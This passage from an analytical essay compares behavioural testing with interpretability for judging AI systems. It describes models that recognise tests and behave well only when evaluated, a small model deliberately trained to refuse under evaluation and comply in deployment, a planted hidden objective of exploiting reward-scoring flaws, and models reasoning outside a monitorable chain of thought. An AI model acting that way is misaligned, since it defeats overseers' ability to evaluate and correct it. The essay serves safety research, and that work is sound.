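They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance or the other mass. When a comparison model received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same search found the correct law every time.

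The strange formulas may not be laws that the transformer uses, since a search of this kind returns a formula even when no simple one fits. It is safer to conclude that the transformer had learned to predict orbits in some way that didn't carry over to forces.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the right set of legal moves. The original training rewarded only predicting the next move, and different boards can be observationally equivalent for that purpose because they allow the same moves.

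### What a short memory adds

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the transformer's failure to missing assumptions and added three. The first was that nearby positions are similar. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. After training, the best linear fit from the network's representations of the bins to the coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Representing positions this inaccurately makes it hard to compute distances, and therefore gravity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead.

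That created a new problem, because small errors build up when a network predicts many steps ahead from its own output. The second assumption was that predictions should be stable against such errors, so they added noise to the positions in the training data. With these two changes, the network predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to them, much as Johannes Kepler did for the planets in the early seventeenth century.

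The third change was to shorten the network's context, the stretch of past positions it could use. Under Newton's laws, if the time steps are short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The planet's acceleration depends on its current position, so its last two positions are enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues found representations of the gravitational force inside a network with a short context, whereas a network with a long context could fit an ellipse through many past points.

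Wentworth's flywheel check uses data to test whether the past matters once the present is known. Liu and colleagues instead built in the assumption that it doesn't. This assumption is much weaker than Newton's law, but it was enough to switch the network from one accurate way of predicting orbits to another.

Already knowing the answer helped them. Someone studying an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how short to make the context, and accurate predictions alone wouldn't show whether the network had found the right mechanism. Their test was also easier in one respect, because their simulated planets orbited a fixed sun of constant strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses and required the transformer to predict forces in different solar systems. The results seem to show that general assumptions can replace some detailed prior knowledge, but not that they would reveal an unknown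 law.

### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

The strongest qualification of Wentworth's claim is a theorem about agents, meaning people or programs that choose actions to achieve a goal. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes good decisions under enough changes to its environment, those decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of it.

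The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a lamp will be lit. An experimenter announces that with probability *q* she will light the lamp by hand, and that otherwise she will press a switch and leave the lamp alone. As she raises *q*, the agent changes its bet from "unlit" to "lit" at *q* = 0.375. An optimal agent changes when the total chance of a lit lamp is one half, so

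0.375 + 0.625 × *p* = 0.5

and *p*, the chance that pressing the switch lights the lamp, is 0.2. She then repeats the experiment while holding the switch off. If the agent now changes its bet at *q* = 0.5, the lamp never lights with the switch off. So the switch influences the lamp, and the experimenter has learned this without looking at either.

The general theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, just as a forecaster's bet doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the experimenter must know what the agent is rewarded for. The list of variables must include any variable that causes two or more of the others. Most importantly, the agent must choose optimally under every mixture of "local" interventions, such as forcing a variable to a value or shifting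 it by a fixed amount. The experimenter can then use the agent's choices to recover the causal structure and probabilities for every variable that affects the reward, except in environments with very finely balanced parameters.

Richens and Everitt also proved an approximate version for imperfect agents. If the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible reward, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

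The theorem doesn't contradict the example of the two gearboxes. It relies on behaviour under a great many system changes, including changes to variables the agent can't observe, while Wentworth was discussing records of ordinary cranking. Someone who can list the variables and intervene on each of them already knows a lot about what is in the box. Richens and Everitt note that with only two variables, ordinary data generally can't show which one causes the other. The transformer that predicted orbits isn't a counterexample to the theorem either, because the theorem requires far more than accuracy on similar solar systems.

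A later paper drops the restriction to agents that don't affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue sequences of goals, such as reaching one place and then another. They assumed that the agent can see the environment's full state, that there are finitely many states, that each can be reached from any other, and that the rules never change. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action indicates which one is more achievable. Many such choices reveal the probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

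√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the number of goals in the longest sequence the agent can handle, and *δ* is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 with 11 goals and 0.07 with 101. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its behaviour gives no information about these probabilities.

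The 2025 result recovers less than the 2024 one in one way, because it gives the probability of each next state but not the causal links between variables within a state. If the gearbox's state consisted only of the positions of the crank and the wheel, the recovered model would still be a black-box model.

Both theorems recover a model of the agent's environment, not of the agent's internal workings. Two agents that always make the same choices would yield the same model, even if one plans ahead and the other looks up every action in a table.

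## Judging an AI system by its behaviour or by its internals

Two agents can make the same choices in every situation tested and then differ in the next one. For someone deciding whether to release an AI system, this is the main reason to care about its internals. Behavioural evaluation judges a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs, while interpretability research tries to explain those outputs by the system's internal computations.

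*Gears vs Behavior* does not discuss whether to judge an AI system by its behaviour or by its internals. It closes by warning machine learning and similar fields that "any field dominated by a gears-less worldview will have its Lucas Critique", but the warning is about the models that researchers fit to the world. Applying it to AI safety means treating the AI itself as the gearbox, the system being modelled. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, did this in February 2023, when he applied Wentworth's distinction to the definitions that interpretability researchers use.

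Wentworth wants to use interpretability to change an AI's goal as well as to inspect the AI. *The Plan* calls for interpretability that keeps working in new situations. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for one that would make a good goal and redirect the AI's planning towards it, a step Wentworth calls "Retarget the Search". He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows which concepts very different minds would share, and that most current interpretability work does little to help with this. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might have no equivalent.

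### What clean tests cannot rule out

One AI system might always refuse to help with cyberattacks, while another refuses only when the request looks like a test. Both would pass every test, so test results can't distinguish them, but evidence from their internals might. If the two systems gave the same safe outputs on every possible input, their internal differences would be harmless, at least until someone changed one of the systems, but nobody can try every input.

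Suppose a company makes 3,000 independent test requests and the system handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. There could still be up to about 1,000 failures in a million requests. The estimate also applies only to requests like those tested, and if the 3,000 tests were rewordings of a single request, they would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

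A distribution shift is more dangerous when the system can detect it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) simulates two agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. The other does so only when there are plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 9 times and the other 8 times. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%. Eight failures in 100,000 runs would normally put the failure rate below about 0.015% with 95% confidence, but the second agent's rate in the new layouts was more than 3,000 times that bound.

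Santos-Grueiro also proves a general result from three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The system can respond to a signal that is correlated with testing, such as the phrasing of a prompt.
- Two possible systems behave identically in every interaction the evaluator can see, but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, both systems are equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no analysis of the results can tell the systems apart.

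The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof would work even if neither system could recognise a test. The signal matters because it explains how such a pair might arise. A system that misbehaved often and at random would soon do so during a test, but one that could tell tests from real use might misbehave often and still pass.

A more useful result limits how much a system's behaviour can change between tests and real use:

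largest difference ≤ √(2*I*)

The left side is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any kind of output. *I* is the information, in nats, that the system's observations give about which setting it is in, if both are equally likely beforehand. If its only clue is right 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and the gap is at most 10 percentage points. A system that misbehaved whenever the clue pointed to real use would misbehave in 55% of real conversations and 45% of tests, so evaluators would be very likely to notice. Making tests more like real use can therefore help a lot, even if the resemblance is imperfect.

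To show that a language model can switch in this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama 3.2 3B, to output "refuse" when its instructions signalled an evaluation and "comply" when they signalled deployment. With the original instructions, it gave the right label for every new request. But in 2,880 trials with reworded instructions, it gave the right label only 459 times, and only one of those correct labels was "comply". In about two-thirds of the trials it gave no valid label. The experiment shows that someone can build such a switch, though a fragile one. It isn't evidence that models develop one without being trained to.

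### Whether real models recognise tests

Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic ran tests for misaligned behaviour on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, then studied this awareness in the model.

A model may treat a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in which the auditors found internal evidence of this in some cases.

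Their tool works on activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes while producing an output. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. But the training rewards good reconstructions whether or not the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

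A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse elsewhere. What evaluators lose is the right to assume that it behaves the same.

### Audits with and without access to internals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for examining AI systems' internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He hopes for an equivalent of an MRI scan that would be likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected developing such a scan to take five to ten years.

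Amodei cites an experiment in which a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and four "blue teams" looked for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots. Three of the blue teams found this hidden objective. They had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that define the network, while the fourth could only converse with the model. As Amodei says, some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But they could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws, so the result doesn't show how much examining the internals helped.

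Later work separates the two kinds of access a little better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents equipped with the description tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that examining individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In these experiments, though, somebody had planted the behaviour, and the tools may do worse on faults that arise by themselves.

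Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", training that aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. A model that has lost the knowledge and one in which it is only suppressed can get the same low score on a test. Most of the methods they examined appear to suppress it. As with the gearbox, the difference matters if someone later changes the system, because further training might bring suppressed knowledge back.

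### Nanda's objection

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that this view holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. A deceptive model can fake its outputs in these tests, but interpretability has serious problems even if no model tries to hide anything.

One problem is superposition, in which a network apparently stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. The tools for separating the concepts make errors. Another problem is that an auditor who understands 99% of a model and finds no deception can't rule it out in the remaining 1%. In practice, researchers have understood much less than 99%. Amodei reports that Anthropic had identified over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Wentworth similarly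 wants his own approach to guarantee that no dangerous reasoning bypasses the parts that researchers can interpret.

Nanda also thinks black-box methods let evaluators do more than ask questions and score the answers. Evaluators can read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, or edit it so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. They can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or offer a model tempting chances to misbehave. Some of these methods weaken the cues a system uses to recognise a test. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's argument said that the past year's black-box methods had been surprisingly good.

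He concludes that neither approach offers high reliability against AI far more capable than people, at least without a breakthrough, and that developers should combine methods that fail in different ways. His case against relying on interpretability alone is convincing, but tests still can't distinguish between two systems that pass them all, so there is still reason to examine the internals.

Nanda favoured chain-of-thought monitoring, among other methods, as an easier way than interpretability to make early powerful systems safer, but it has become less dependable since 2025. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring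 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey says these trends make it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

Superposition may be less of an obstacle than Nanda thought. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for it. They could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in size or training data, they could easily interpret 99–100% of them. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, parts that each make sense might still combine to do something nobody expected, which is another of Nanda's worries.

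Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, both teams seem to prefer partial mechanism models that become useful soon to a complete one that might be finished too late.

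### Reading internals without understanding them

Some tools for examining an AI system's internals are themselves black-box models. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To make a lie detector, researchers record activations during honest and dishonest answers, label each one, and fit a formula that separates them, much as in the gearbox contest but with activations in place of crank readings. The activations are a side channel, but the probe doesn't describe how the AI produces a lie. If most of the dishonest examples happened to be about money, the probe might be detecting talk of money instead.

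Probes can still be very useful. Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than individual neurons did. The problem is again distribution shift. When a commenter mentioned a deception probe with 95–99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

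A mechanism model of a network has to describe what the network's parts do. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that "Dallas" activates an internal feature for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". They could refute this account even if the model always answered correctly. If replacing the Texas feature with one for California didn't change the answer to "Sacramento", the account would be wrong or incomplete.

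Chan's example shows how easily people can mistake one kind of claim for the other. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a kind of attention head called an "induction head" helps the network predict "Curie" by copying what followed "Marie" the first time.

Researchers have defined these heads in two ways. Under the behavioural definition, an induction head is any head that scores highly on this kind of copying when the network reads repeated random sequences. The mechanistic definition requires a particular arrangement of parts. For example, an earlier head might mark each word with the one before it, so that "Curie" is marked "Marie". The induction head would then find the mark that matches the current word.

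The definitions pick out different heads. Heads that meet the behavioural definition often do other things too, even in very small networks, so disabling such a head may have effects that the copying test didn't reveal. Chan often met people who confused the definitions and so overestimated how well researchers understood large models. Measuring the copying requires access to the network's internals, but the test treats the head itself as a black box.

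Chan thinks behavioural definitions are sometimes better than mechanistic ones. An AI that seizes power is a disaster whatever its mechanism, and a behavioural definition is usually easier to check. It is also safer when people are confused. Scientists once wrongly explained fire as the escape of a substance called phlogiston. A behavioural definition of fire as "the hot, orange stuff you can cook with" was never very informative, but it has held up.

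### What a clean result is worth

If an AI system passes all its tests, an evaluator can put an upper limit on its failure rate for similar inputs, provided that the system can't distinguish test inputs from real ones and nobody changes it afterwards. If an inspection of the system's internals finds no faults, the system probably has none of the faults the tool can detect in the parts it covers. The less often the tool misses such faults, the more likely this is.

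Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it would recognise all 3,000 tests, it would pass them all. A harmless model would pass them too, so a clean result leaves the chance at 10%. Now suppose an inspection detects such objectives 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance is

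(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Suppose another method would catch half of the objectives that the inspection misses. If it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Nanda hopes for this benefit from combining methods, but it disappears if the methods all miss the same things.

The 80% is the hardest number to justify. Evaluators would have to estimate it mostly from models in which someone had planted an objective, and the objective in a new model might be hidden differently. If they used a probe, they would have to assume that the new model's activations resemble the ones the probe was fitted to, whereas a mechanism model would let them check whether the parts it describes are still there and still work the same way.
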